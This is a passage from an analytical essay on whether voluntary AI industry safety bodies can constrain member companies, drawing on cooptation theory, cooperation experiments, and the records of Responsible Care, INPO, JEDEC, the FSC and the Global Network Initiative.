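Hirschman's account leaves open how much a seat is worth to the person in it. Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on US federal urban programmes, proposed an eight-rung scale of participation in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). On the lowest two rungs (manipulation and therapy), officials only pretend to involve people. On the next three (informing, consultation and placation), which Arnstein called tokenism, people can hear or speak but have no assurance that officials will act. People gain a real share in decisions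 only on the top three (partnership, delegated power and citizen control).

Placation, on Arnstein's ladder, resembles what a safety body might offer its critics. In her examples, officials put a few hand-picked poor residents on a board where the majority could outvote them. If those residents answered to no organised community, nobody outside the board could hold them to anything. She thought partnership worked best when residents' leaders were accountable to such a community and had money to pay for their time and hire their own experts. The outside experts in the Frontier Model Forum's working groups are closest to consultation on her ladder.

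### Why a seat needs a threat behind it

Political scientists have studied cooptation most closely in dictatorships, where the ruler's allies have no court that can make him keep a bargain. The members of a voluntary safety body may be in much the same position with their strongest member.

In articles published in 2006 and 2007, Jennifer Gandhi and Adam Przeworski asked why many dictators have legislatures and parties. They argued that a ruler sometimes needs his opponents' cooperation or fears their rebellion, and that a legislature gives selected opponents a place to bargain over policy. They compared dictatorships between 1946 and 1996 and found that rulers who provided fewer of these institutions than their circumstances required tended to lose power sooner.

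On this account, opponents get concessions only if they can cause trouble or have something the ruler wants. That condition includes critics with a large public following but excludes unknown ones. The outcome Gandhi and Przeworski measured, the ruler's survival, shows only that cooptation worked for the ruler. The equivalent for a safety body would be fewer public attacks on its member companies, which could happen without any improvement in their testing.

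Carles Boix and Milan Svolik (2013) argue that a dictator's allies can hold him to a promise to share power only by threatening to remove him, and they often can't see whether he is keeping it. They may revolt over a shortage that was an accident, or miss a seizure of power until it is too late. Regular meetings in a council or legislature let them compare what he promised with what he does, so they rebel by mistake less often.

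Council meetings let the ruler's allies see whether he breaks the bargain, but they don't create the threat of revolt, so they can't restrain him once he is strong enough to survive one. A seat in a safety body could similarly let members check promises and shorten the detection lag, but it would bind a company only if the other members could punish a breach. Developers could withhold pooled computing power, as in the earlier example. Critics can usually only publicize a breach, and a confidentiality agreement can prevent much of that.

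Research on cooptation between great powers is closer to the case of rival companies, because the parties compete and each can survive alone. Andreas Kruck and Bernhard Zangl (2019) treat this cooptation as a trade in which established powers offer a rising power privileges in an international institution, such as a larger say in decisions, in return for its support of the institution. The trade holds only if each side has something the other wants and expects the other to deliver it. A safety body that grants a company a board seat at once gives up the privilege before receiving the good conduct it hopes for. It would keep more influence if the company's vote, or its access to shared resources, depended on continued compliance.

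### Talk and punishment in the laboratory

In historical cases, opponents who accept a seat may already be more cooperative than those who refuse. Experimenters can avoid this selection problem by deciding who gets to talk, vote or punish.

In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) studied groups of eight players who, in each round, divided tokens between a safe investment with a fixed return and a common pool. The pool paid well at first, but each token put into it lowered the return on the others, much as each extra boat in a crowded fishery lowers the catch for the rest. A group earned the most when its members put in 36 tokens in total. Game theory predicted that self-interested players would put in 64. Groups that couldn't communicate put in even more than that.

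The researchers then let some groups talk, some pay a fee to fine another player, and some do both. The percentages below are for the version with the larger stock of tokens, which made overuse easier. They give the group's gain from the pool, minus the cost of any fines, as a share of the most it could have gained.

| What the group could do | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% |
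| Talk once | 55% |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% |
| Fine one another without talking | 9% |
| Talk once, with fines provided by the experimenters | 67% |
| Talk once and choose to adopt fines | 90% |

Talking helped even though nobody enforced the players' promises. Players saw only the group's total after each round, so they could complain about cheating but not identify the cheater. Fines without talk reduced overuse, but players spent so much on punishing each other that the group ended up poorer than with no fines. Some fined players who had behaved well, apparently in revenge for earlier fines.

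The groups that adopted their own fines did best, but groups willing to set up fines may have been more cooperative from the start. The 23-point difference between fines a group adopted and fines the experimenters provided could come from making the choice, from the kind of group that makes it, or from both.

The benefit of talking holds up well across studies. Daniel Balliet's 2010 meta-analysis combined 45 results from earlier experiments and found that communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation, a large effect for this kind of research. The effect was 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face discussion but only 0.46 for written messages, and it was stronger in larger groups. The experiments therefore support a standing committee whose members meet in person more than a statement that companies sign and file away.

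Punishment alone has a weaker record. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) describes an experiment by researchers at Arizona State University and Indiana University, again including Elinor Ostrom. Players moved figures around a screen to collect tokens from a shared, renewable supply, and talking worked better than fining. The setting was more lifelike than the 1992 game because players had to watch the resource and decide in real time when to harvest.

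Juan Camilo Cárdenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis ran a similar game with villagers in Colombia who used local forests. Players in five villages could talk face to face, while those in five others were each required to harvest the amount that was best for the group, with a one in 16 chance of inspection in each round and a penalty for anyone over the limit. The players under the rule harvested more than those who could only talk. This is evidence against weakly enforced outside rules more than against outside rules in general, since a regulator that inspected every player in every round might have done much better.

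### Rules that people vote for

Voting on a rule is more specific to membership than talking, since outsiders can talk too. In *Institutions and Behavior*, Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) separated the effect of voting from any differences between people who vote for strict rules and people who don't.

In one experiment, 276 Brown University students in anonymous groups of four played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, each round with a randomly chosen partner from their group. Two players who cooperated earned 50 points each, and two who defected earned 40. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 60 and left the other with 10. Cooperation fell from 32% in the first round to 7% in the tenth.

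Every student then voted on whether to fine players who defected against a cooperator, which would cut the defector's earnings from 60 points to 48. In some groups a computer followed the majority. In others it ignored the votes and decided at random whether to apply the fine. The students learned which had happened, then played ten more rounds. Because the computer chose at random which groups' votes to ignore, the researchers could compare students who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, but differed in whether the majority or the computer had imposed it. The table gives the percentage who cooperated in the first round after the vote.

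| How the player had voted | Fine chosen by the group | Fine imposed by the computer | No fine, by the group's choice | No fine, by the computer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82% | 58% | 24% | 24% |
| Against the fine | 41% | 42% | 15% | 4% |
| Everyone | 72% | 50% | 18% | 15% |

Among students who wanted the fine, the cooperation rate was 24 percentage points higher when their group had chosen it. The difference persisted through the ten rounds after the vote, ranging from 20 to 32 points, but it was statistically significant in only seven of them, even at the lenient 10% level.

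Dal Bó and colleagues then split up the 55-point difference between groups that voted the fine in and groups that voted it down. About 4 points came from the mix of voters, since groups that chose the fine contained more of its supporters. The fine itself accounted for 36, measured by its effect when the computer imposed it. The remaining 14 came from having chosen it.

The money at stake explains little of this. Even with the fine in place, a player who cared only about earnings would have needed to be at least 94% sure that the partner would cooperate before doing the same. When 72% of players cooperate, a defector can expect about 46 points a round and a cooperator about 39. Many students who cooperated were either too optimistic about their partners or willing to lose a few points to follow a rule they had helped to make. The researchers also tested whether the vote had its effect by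 showing players that others wanted to cooperate, and concluded that this didn't account for it.

Students who had voted against the fine are the more worrying case for a safety body. At first they cooperated at the same rate whether the group or the computer had decided, though the estimate is rough because only 17 of them ended up under a fine their group had chosen. From the third round, they cooperated more for a few rounds when the group had decided, partly because they were meeting more cooperative partners, but the difference later faded. A developer outvoted by its fellow members is in the same position, and the experiment gives little reason to expect that having had a vote will make it keep the rule.

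Requiring unanimity would prevent members from being outvoted, but each member could then hold out for a weaker rule. The experiment doesn't show whether unanimity is better than majority rule, because the fine was fixed in advance and nobody could bargain over its size. Some members might also fail to see the value of a strict rule. Almost half the students (129) voted against a fine that made mutual cooperation sustainable. Students with higher mathematics scores were more likely to vote for it, and in a later review Dal Bó presents an experiment in which support for efficient rules also seemed to depend on how well people understood the situation.

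The vote effect doesn't appear in every experiment. *The Democracy Effect* introduces another way to remove selection, by weighting each type of voter by its share of the whole population. This method confirms the original result in the 2010 data, but it shows no effect in an experiment where people did actual work for pay and their earnings did not depend on anyone else's effort.

One possible explanation is that voting helps when people need confidence that others will do their part. If so, it should help more with a rule about release timing, where each developer worries about what the others will do, than with a rule about internal record-keeping. But the two experiments also differed in other ways, and we can't tell from a single null result which difference mattered.

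### When people can choose a strict body

Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006) gave people a choice closer to joining a body than to voting inside one. In each of 30 rounds, 84 participants chose between two communities, then decided how much money to put into their community's common fund. In one community, members could pay to punish or reward one another after seeing what each had contributed. The other community had no punishments or rewards.

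Only about a third of participants chose the community with punishments at first. Its members contributed roughly 90% of their money on average over the experiment, compared with about 14% in the other community, where contributions eventually collapsed. People moved as they saw that members of the community with punishments earned more. By the last round more than nine in ten had joined it, and many former free riders began contributing heavily as soon as they arrived.

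This is encouraging for an inclusive body with strict rules, because the newcomers weren't a select group of cooperators. But the design helped a lot, because each fund paid only the members of its own community, so free riders had to join the strict community to share in its success. An AI company that stays outside a safety body still benefits when accident risk in the industry falls. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the value of limiting benefits to members, but much weaker evidence that strict rules alone will attract reluctant developers.

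Peer punishment can also be used against people who cooperate. In a study published in 2008, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran the same punishment game with 1,120 participants in 16 cities around the world. In some cities, including Athens and Muscat, players spent a good deal on punishing people who had contributed more than they had. Where this was common, the chance to punish did little to raise cooperation. A safety body could have a similar problem if lax members sat on its disciplinary committee and punished a member whose stricter testing made them look bad.

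### How much can students tell us about companies?

The students at Brown earned an average of $24.68 for a little more than half an hour. Defecting against a cooperator brought an extra 20 cents before the fine. People may honour a vote when it costs them a few cents but abandon it when it would block a release worth billions of dollars. The 24-point effect is therefore almost no guide to the size of any effect on a frontier developer.

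Companies also decide differently from individuals. Tim Wildschut and colleagues (2003) reviewed 130 comparisons and found that groups generally behaved more competitively towards other groups than individuals did towards one another. A student who feels bound by a vote can act on that feeling, but a lab's representative on a safety body must persuade a chief executive who didn't attend the meeting, and perhaps investors who never heard of the rule. Dal Bó and colleagues add that their players all faced identical payoffs and that unequal payoffs could change the results. Labs' payoffs do differ, because a lab that is behind has more to gain from skipping a test than one that is ahead.

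However, the students were anonymous, whereas AI developers know one another, have reputations to protect, and can write detailed agreements with the help of lawyers. People who can talk and who know each other's history usually cooperate more than strangers who can't, so companies may cooperate more than the students did in the laboratory game.

Some evidence also suggests that people who cooperate in these games cooperate at work. Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt (2008) ran a contribution game with fishers on a lake in north-eastern Brazil and measured their nets. The fishers who contributed more in the game used nets with wider mesh, which let young fish escape and breed. The game resembled the fishers' livelihood, and each fisher chose his own net.

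*Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1999) reviews field research on more than 100 irrigation systems in Nepal. Farmers who ran their own channels, built from mud, rock and timber, got higher yields than farmers on systems that national agencies had built with concrete and iron. This supports the idea that people keep rules they make themselves. But the farmers also lived beside the channel and could see who took too much water. AI developers can't watch their competitors' training runs in the same way, and those competitors may be based in another country.

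Hardly any of this research bears on critics, because the players who talked, voted and punished all had their own money at stake, as rival developers do. Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher (2004) came closer to the critic's position by having an observer with nothing at stake watch two people play a prisoner's dilemma. Nearly half of the observers paid to punish a player who had defected against a cooperator. An evaluator inside a lab would be less safe than these observers, since the players couldn't cut off their funding, revoke their access or decline to invite them back.

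## Have rivals in other industries behaved better after joining a common body?

Companies have far more at stake than students in a laboratory. Chemical manufacturers and nuclear utilities have run common safety bodies for decades, and public records show much of what their plants released and how often things went wrong. Many chemical firms stayed outside their industry's programme, so researchers can try to separate the effect of joining from existing differences between firms that joined and firms that didn't.

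### Why chemical companies made a common promise

In December 1984 a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked poisonous gas that killed thousands of people. The disaster also hurt companies unconnected with the plant. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, call this shared reputation a "reputational" commons, a resource that every company in the industry depends on and any one can damage.

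In October 1989 the main US trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted the Responsible Care programme and required every member to take part. Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, accident prevention, workers' health, emergency planning, transport, and the safe use of products by customers.

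The codes prescribed procedures but not results. For example, a member had to work towards an "ongoing reduction" of waste but chose its own target. King and Lenox note that using less office paper could have met the requirement. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could revoke the membership of a persistent offender, but it had expelled nobody for breaking the codes when King and Lenox wrote.

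There were reasons to think the association might improve its members' behavior without penalties. Executives don't like admitting to their peers that they have fallen behind, and the association held thousands of meetings a year where leading firms could press laggards to improve. Engineers could also learn cheaper ways to cut waste from each other.

But a body like this is open to adverse selection. If outsiders can't tell clean companies from dirty ones, membership is most valuable to the dirty ones, which are more likely to face lawsuits, protests and inspections. After an accident, a dirty company can point to its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice. A clean company gains less and may not want its name on the same list. There is also a risk of moral hazard, which means taking less care once something else protects you from the consequences. A company that joined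 in good faith might relax because membership had reduced the outside pressure on it. A study therefore has to separate differences in who joins from changes in how members behave after joining.

### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox followed about 1,500 chemical firms with 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions reports that US plants must file with the government. About 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected from a plant of the same size in the same line of business.

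Membership showed signs of adverse selection. Firms that polluted more than others of their size and type were more likely to be members in 1990, and so were firms in dirtier parts of the industry. Large and well-known companies also joined more often, probably because the industry's bad reputation harmed them more.

Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was 0.045 points a year on the researchers' scale of relative emissions, about a ninth of the typical variation in a firm's yearly change. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, to remove permanent differences between firms, they could no longer distinguish the effect of membership from zero. This comparison is a weak test because it relies on the few firms that joined or left after 1990.

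Comparing each group with its own record before the programme is more informative, because it allows for differences that already existed between members and non-members. After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest the programme may have helped most by drawing attention to the companies outside it. They also warn that members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

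Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, which Lenox attributed mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency. Members' pollution was therefore not necessarily rising.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed selection more directly by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. In their example, local pressure to clean up a Dow plant in New Jersey might make it worthwhile for Dow to join Responsible Care, since it would have to do some of the work anyway. That pressure gives Dow no direct reason to reduce pollution at a plant in Louisiana. If pollution at plants like the one in Louisiana still changes when pressure elsewhere pushes their owners into the programme, membership is the likely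 cause.

The final results, published in 2013, cover 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to undoing nearly four years of that decline.

The method assumes that what happens in New Jersey affects Louisiana only through membership. If Dow's engineers carried cleaner methods from one plant to the other, the estimate would understate the harm from membership. If Dow instead moved its dirtiest production to Louisiana, the estimate would overstate it. The result also depends on the sample and on how pollution is measured. An earlier draft, which covered 2,735 plants and measured pollution per employee, found no average reduction, and found increases of 7–9% in toxic air pollution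 in only some versions of the analysis. In that draft, the programme led a small group of plants to pollute less per employee and a much larger group to pollute more. The exact figure of 15.9% therefore deserves little weight, but neither pair of researchers found any sign that joining made the average company cleaner.

The programme may still have achieved its founders' main aim of protecting the industry's common reputation, even though members cut pollution no faster than competitors that had not joined. Michael Barnett and Andrew King (2008) found that after the programme began, an accident at one chemical company did less damage to the share prices of the others.

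### Why accidents were different

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found a much better result for accidents. They studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms over the same years, again correcting for the kind of firm that joined. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69%. When they matched members' plants with similar-looking plants outside the programme, the reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. These estimates are so far apart that the size of the effect is uncertain, but both are improvements.

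The most likely reason for the contrast is that the two kinds of harm affect different people. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, so a manager who learns a safer method from another member has a strong reason to use it. Toxic emissions mostly harm people outside the plant, and reducing them costs money that the company may never get back. If AI is similar, membership should help most with accidents that would hurt the developer itself, such as the theft of its models, and least with dangers to everyone else.

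Even the gain in safety may not have lasted. In *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) found no significant reduction in accidents among members from 1995 to 2010. They suggest that the benefit was limited to the early years and the companies that joined first, or that the rest of the industry had caught up.

### What outside certification changed

In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign group, tested members' promises by telephoning 192 member plants with nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. Li and colleagues report that when the group repeated the exercise in 1998, only a quarter of plants were willing and able to provide the information.

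By then the association had introduced reviews by teams of chemical managers and selected outsiders, including someone from the local community. These reviews were not very demanding. Nash explains in *Industry Codes of Practice* that a team would check whether a company had a written plan for a transport accident, but not whether the plan was any good.

In 2002 the association, by then renamed the American Chemistry Council, approved certification by independent auditors. Certification became compulsory in 2005, and every member had to hold a certificate by the end of 2007 and renew it every three years. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credits his and Lenox's work with helping the programme achieve its promise.

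Later studies didn't find the improvement reformers had hoped for. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with others before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. On average, certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect. Both teams corrected for differences between firms that join and firms that don't. The results make a large benefit unlikely, though a small one is still possible.

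This may be because the auditors examined a company's management practices, which can improve without the company polluting less. Certification may also have required little that the law didn't already, since Li and colleagues note that by 2002 the association recognised that US regulation had caught up with its own requirements. The White House Accord could have a similar problem if auditors confirm that a lab has an internal safety team without finding out whether its models are any safer.

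### Does the threat of expulsion keep bad members out?

King and Lenox blamed Responsible Care's poor results on its lack of penalties. Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash explored that explanation in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003), which compares Responsible Care with programmes for chemical distributors, forestry and paper companies, and textile manufacturers. They asked whether more polluting firms were more likely to join each programme. Such firms were more likely to join Responsible Care, and Lenox and Nash concluded that a programme needs explicit sanctions, above all a credible threat of expulsion, to avoid this adverse selection.

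The forestry association had expelled members for not following its programme. The chemical distributors' code required members to stop dealing with customers who handled products irresponsibly. The textile programme was optional, and according to Nash only about a third of the association's members took part. Those that did tended to supply brands such as Gap and Levi's, which had their own codes.

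Four programmes in four industries is a small sample, and expulsion wasn't the only difference between them. A textile company that joined to please Levi's would probably have had a good environmental record however its association treated offenders. The comparison is also about who joins, so it can show that a strict programme has cleaner members, but not that the programme made them cleaner.

A body also depends on its members' fees, so it loses money when it expels them. The chemical association tried milder pressure first. In 1996 it began giving a committee of its board the names of companies that had fallen behind, and committee members urged those companies to do more. In 2000 it decided to rank all 191 members on parts of their performance and circulate the list among them. According to Nash, some firms reportedly resigned under the pressure. Their departure would have improved the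 average record of the remaining members without making any plant safer.

Shaming and expulsion therefore do little to influence a company that is content to leave. A body has much more influence over its members when leaving is expensive, as it was for nuclear utilities.

### How nuclear utilities policed one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a US nuclear plant joined. The title of Joseph Rees's book on this history, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to the utilities' fear that a serious accident at any one plant could close them all.

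INPO's early leaders came from the US Navy's nuclear programme and brought its habit of close inspection. Every year or two, an INPO team spends about two weeks at each plant. The team includes experienced staff on loan from other utilities, so the inspectors can recognise a badly run control room. They watch operators at work, question managers, and report what they find to the company's chief executive. INPO also gives the plant an overall rating from 1 (the best) to 5.

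The public doesn't see INPO's ratings, but rival executives do. At a private annual meeting, INPO's president showed the chief executives how each plant had scored. An executive near the bottom had to sit among peers who knew that his plant could ruin their business. Chemical executives could be embarrassed in much the same way, but they had usually written their own assessments, while INPO's came from people who had spent two weeks inside the plant.

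A bad rating could also cost a utility money, because the utilities' jointly owned insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, considered the ratings when it set premiums. It also required its customers to belong to INPO. Insurance can make a company more careless, because somebody else will pay for the damage. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm overall only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Nuclear Electric could rely on INPO's inspections for this, and INPO already knew each plant well.

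The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can order a plant to shut down, stood behind both. Rees called it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO normally kept its findings from the public, but King and Lenox report that it twice chose to share an assessment with the NRC, which then inspected for itself and in one case ordered a shutdown.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO depended on the regulator. During the 1980s INPO repeatedly warned the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, about how it ran the plant, but the company's leaders did too little. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been asleep on duty. INPO then had much more leverage. In January 1988 its president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry and the nation, and that corporate management was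 the problem. Within months the company's chief executive and president had left. The plant restarted in 1989.

Rees treats the case as a turning point for INPO, but the company had been a member throughout, and years of inspections, poor reports and pressure from peers had failed to change it. Once the government had made delay very expensive, INPO contributed a diagnosis of the management's failings and the rest of the industry's support for acting on it.

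### How much of the nuclear record belongs to INPO?

Plants became much more reliable. James Ellis, then INPO's president, told the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 that a typical plant had seven automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and none by 2010. Its workers' collective exposure to radiation had fallen to a sixth of the earlier level. Safety systems shut a plant down automatically when they detect a problem, so the shutdown figure measures how often something went wrong rather than how close a plant came to disaster. Ellis had an interest in protecting his institute's reputation, but plants also had to report their shutdowns to the NRC.

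It is much harder to say how much of this INPO caused. In the chemical industry researchers could compare members with non-members, but every nuclear utility joined INPO at almost the same time, leaving no non-members for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that this is typical of concentrated industries and makes a programme's effect difficult to identify. Universal membership does rule out one kind of selection, since INPO can't have looked good merely by admitting the best companies.

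Regulation is the most serious rival explanation. After Three Mile Island, the NRC ordered changes to control rooms, operator training and emergency planning, and stationed its own inspectors at the plants. These reforms came at the same time as INPO and addressed many of the same faults. The Peach Bottom case also suggests that regulation and INPO worked together, in which case their effects may not be separable.

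Experience must account for some of the improvement too. Dozens of reactors started up in the 1980s, and new plants tend to have more unplanned shutdowns while their operators learn how to run them. About a dozen reactors then closed for good between 1989 and 1998. Some had long records of trouble, and their closure improved the industry's average even if no other plant changed. Utilities also had their own financial reason to prevent shutdowns, because they lose revenue whenever a reactor is idle.

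Changes of ownership came too late to explain most of the fall in reactor shutdowns. From the late 1990s, as states opened their electricity markets to competition, almost half of US reactors passed from regulated utilities to companies that sold power at market prices. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) linked deregulation and the consolidation that followed to a 10% rise in operating efficiency, but shutdowns had already fallen a long way before these changes began.

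Before those sales, INPO's members barely competed, which is a common objection to taking it as a model for AI. Each utility sold power in its own territory at prices set by the state, so it lost no customers by teaching another utility to run a reactor. After the sales, many of them did compete. Catherine Hausman (2014) compared reactors that were sold with those that were not and found that safety didn't deteriorate, and on some measures improved. Stronger competition evidently did not undo the industry's safety practices, at least while INPO, the insurer and the NRC were all in place. The comparison with AI is still limited, because a new AI model can make a rival's obsolete within months, and a better-run reactor doesn't do that to a competitor's reactor.

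INPO also missed problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The damage had built up over years in which both INPO and the NRC had inspected the plant.

### A member that used its seat against the others

Chemical companies and utilities could fall short of the common rules, but membership didn't help them harm the other members. The case of Rambus, a California company that designs memory technology, shows how membership can help a company do that. Like many of the defections that matter for AI, its conduct involved information that members share before they agree on a rule.

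JEDEC is an industry body that sets standards for memory chips, so that chips from different manufacturers work in the same computers. Rambus made its money by licensing patents and belonged to JEDEC from early 1992 until 1996. JEDEC expected members to disclose patents relevant to a standard while the committee could still choose another design. While Rambus attended the meetings, it amended its pending patent applications to cover features the committee was discussing, without telling the committee. By 2000 manufacturers had committed to the standards and could not easily change course. Rambus demanded royalties and sued those that refused to pay.

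Rambus replied that its founders had filed the original application in 1990, before the company joined JEDEC, and that it was entitled to claim everything they had invented. In 2001 a jury in Virginia found that the company had committed fraud. A federal appeals court reversed the verdict in 2003. It criticised JEDEC's disclosure policy for a "staggering lack of defining details" and held that, on the evidence, Rambus had not broken the duty as the policy defined it.

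The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, ruled in 2006 that Rambus had deceived JEDEC and unlawfully gained a monopoly. Another appeals court set that decision aside in 2008. The judges reasoned that JEDEC might have adopted the same designs even if it had known about the patents, and only asked for better licensing terms. They did not consider losing the chance of a lower price to be the kind of harm to competition that the law prohibits. In Europe, Rambus settled in 2009 by agreeing to limit its royalties for five years, without a finding that it had broken the law.

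Rambus's behavior partly reflects the kind of firm it was. It made its money from patents, which gave it a motive to exploit the standard that most chip manufacturers lacked, and it would have had that motive outside JEDEC too. But membership let it see where the standard was heading while it could still adjust its patent claims. JEDEC could do little in response, because Rambus had already left and the disclosure rule was too vague for a court to enforce. An AI developer could similarly learn in a safety body's working group which safeguards other members were about to adopt, then patent them or time a release to take advantage of the delay while the others adopted them.

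The table sets out what each body could do to a member and what happened.

| Body | Sanction | Outside check | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1989–2001 | Pressure from other members; expulsion possible but not used | None at first; limited reviews from the mid-1990s | Pollution 15.9% higher than at similar plants outside; 0.66 to 3 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year |
| Responsible Care, from 2005 | Certificate required for membership | Independent auditors, every three years | No detectable effect of certification on emissions or accidents |
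| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Ratings shown to rival chief executives; higher insurance premiums; referral to the regulator | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Automatic shutdowns at a typical plant fell from seven a year to none; no comparison group |
| JEDEC, 1990s | No effective penalty for a member that had left | Courts and competition authorities, years later | One documented case; US rulings against Rambus overturned, royalties limited in Europe |

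## What happens when critics are given seats?

Chemical companies and nuclear utilities mostly policed their own peers, but companies in some other industries have shared power with campaigners who had spent years attacking them. In each of these cases, the questions are whether the companies behaved differently and whether the critics stayed free to object. Critics may keep objecting but change nothing, or they may win better rules and then stop objecting, as Selznick's theory of cooptation would predict.

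### Two labels for timber

In 1993 environmental groups, timber traders and indigenous organisations founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), a year after governments failed to agree on a binding forest treaty at the Rio Earth Summit. The FSC writes rules for logging, and auditors certify the forests that follow them. Its members vote in three chambers (economic, social and environmental) with a third of the votes each, so timber companies can't change the rules by themselves, however many join.

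The American Forest & Paper Association, the forest industry's main US trade body, launched the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) in 1994 and required its members to take part. Companies ran the programme and at first reported on their own forests. It had some discipline, since it was the forestry programme in Lenox and Nash's comparison that had expelled members.

Environmental groups had little control over the SFI, but they helped to change it. They published comparisons of the two labels and pressed large buyers to demand certified wood, which Home Depot promised to favour in 1999. From the late 1990s the SFI introduced outside audits and moved its rule-writing to a separate board, and in 2007 it split from the trade association. Its own board now reserves equal numbers of seats for economic, environmental and social interests. Christine Overdevest (2010) argues that the public comparisons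 raised the SFI's standards.

The FSC's rules have stayed stricter on some points. The SFI lets a company's clear-cuts average up to 120 acres, whereas the FSC's 2010 US standard limited the average to 40 acres for even-aged forests on the Pacific coast. But these stricter rules may not have changed how anyone logs, because a company can pick the label that suits what it already does.

Studies that correct for this have mixed results. Daniela Miteva and colleagues (2015) compared Indonesian villages in FSC-certified logging areas with similar villages elsewhere, and estimated that certification had cut deforestation by five percentage points between 2000 and 2008. Allen Blackman and colleagues (2018) found no detectable effect in Mexico. Neither study covered the SFI, so we can't tell from them whether giving critics votes protected more forest than an industry-run label would have.

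The critics could still object. Greenpeace, an FSC member, complained in 2011 about violence against villagers in the Democratic Republic of Congo that involved a subsidiary of the timber company Danzer. The FSC cut ties with Danzer in 2013 and readmitted it conditionally the next year. In 2018 Greenpeace International left the FSC, saying that certification no longer protected forests reliably, especially in high-risk regions.

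### Why the Electronic Frontier Foundation resigned twice

In 2005 a Chinese court jailed the journalist Shi Tao after Yahoo gave the authorities data about his email account. Microsoft, Google and Yahoo later joined human rights groups, academics and investors to found the Global Network Initiative (GNI), which began work in 2008. Member companies promise to protect users' privacy and free expression when governments demand data or censorship, and outside assessors review how they keep that promise.

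The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, helped negotiate GNI's founding and left in October 2013, four months after Edward Snowden began to reveal how the US National Security Agency collected data from internet companies. In its resignation letter, EFF (2013) complained that secret government orders stopped member companies from telling other members what they had been forced to do, though it didn't accuse the companies of lying. EFF could therefore no longer sign joint statements about the security of their products, and it doubted that any audit, however independent, would uncover the secret measures. It preferred to publish what it knew "under our own name, with our own provisos".

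Three months later, the Global Network Initiative (GNI) released assessments of Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, which are summarised in its *GNI Presents 2013 Annual Report* (2014). GNI's board judged that all three companies were complying, but the assessors couldn't examine secret US orders, which was the gap EFF had described.

In its resignation letter, EFF also gave GNI some of the credit for real changes in conduct. Many large companies had begun to publish transparency reports, and GNI's members were speeding up human rights cases on their own services. This is good evidence because EFF had little reason to flatter a group it was leaving. But the public outcry over Shi Tao might have produced some of the same changes without GNI.

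More critics left the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in 2016. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights objected in *Why We're Leaving the Global Network Initiative* (2016) that the board had retreated from examining whether companies met GNI's standards, and that GNI struggled to do its most basic work on a budget of well under $1 million. Human Rights in China, a founding member, resigned a few months later and called for meaningful compliance and rigorous checks in *HRIC Resigns Global Network Initiative Membership* (2016). Each departure removed a member that wanted stricter checks, which probably made the remaining critics easier for companies to satisfy.

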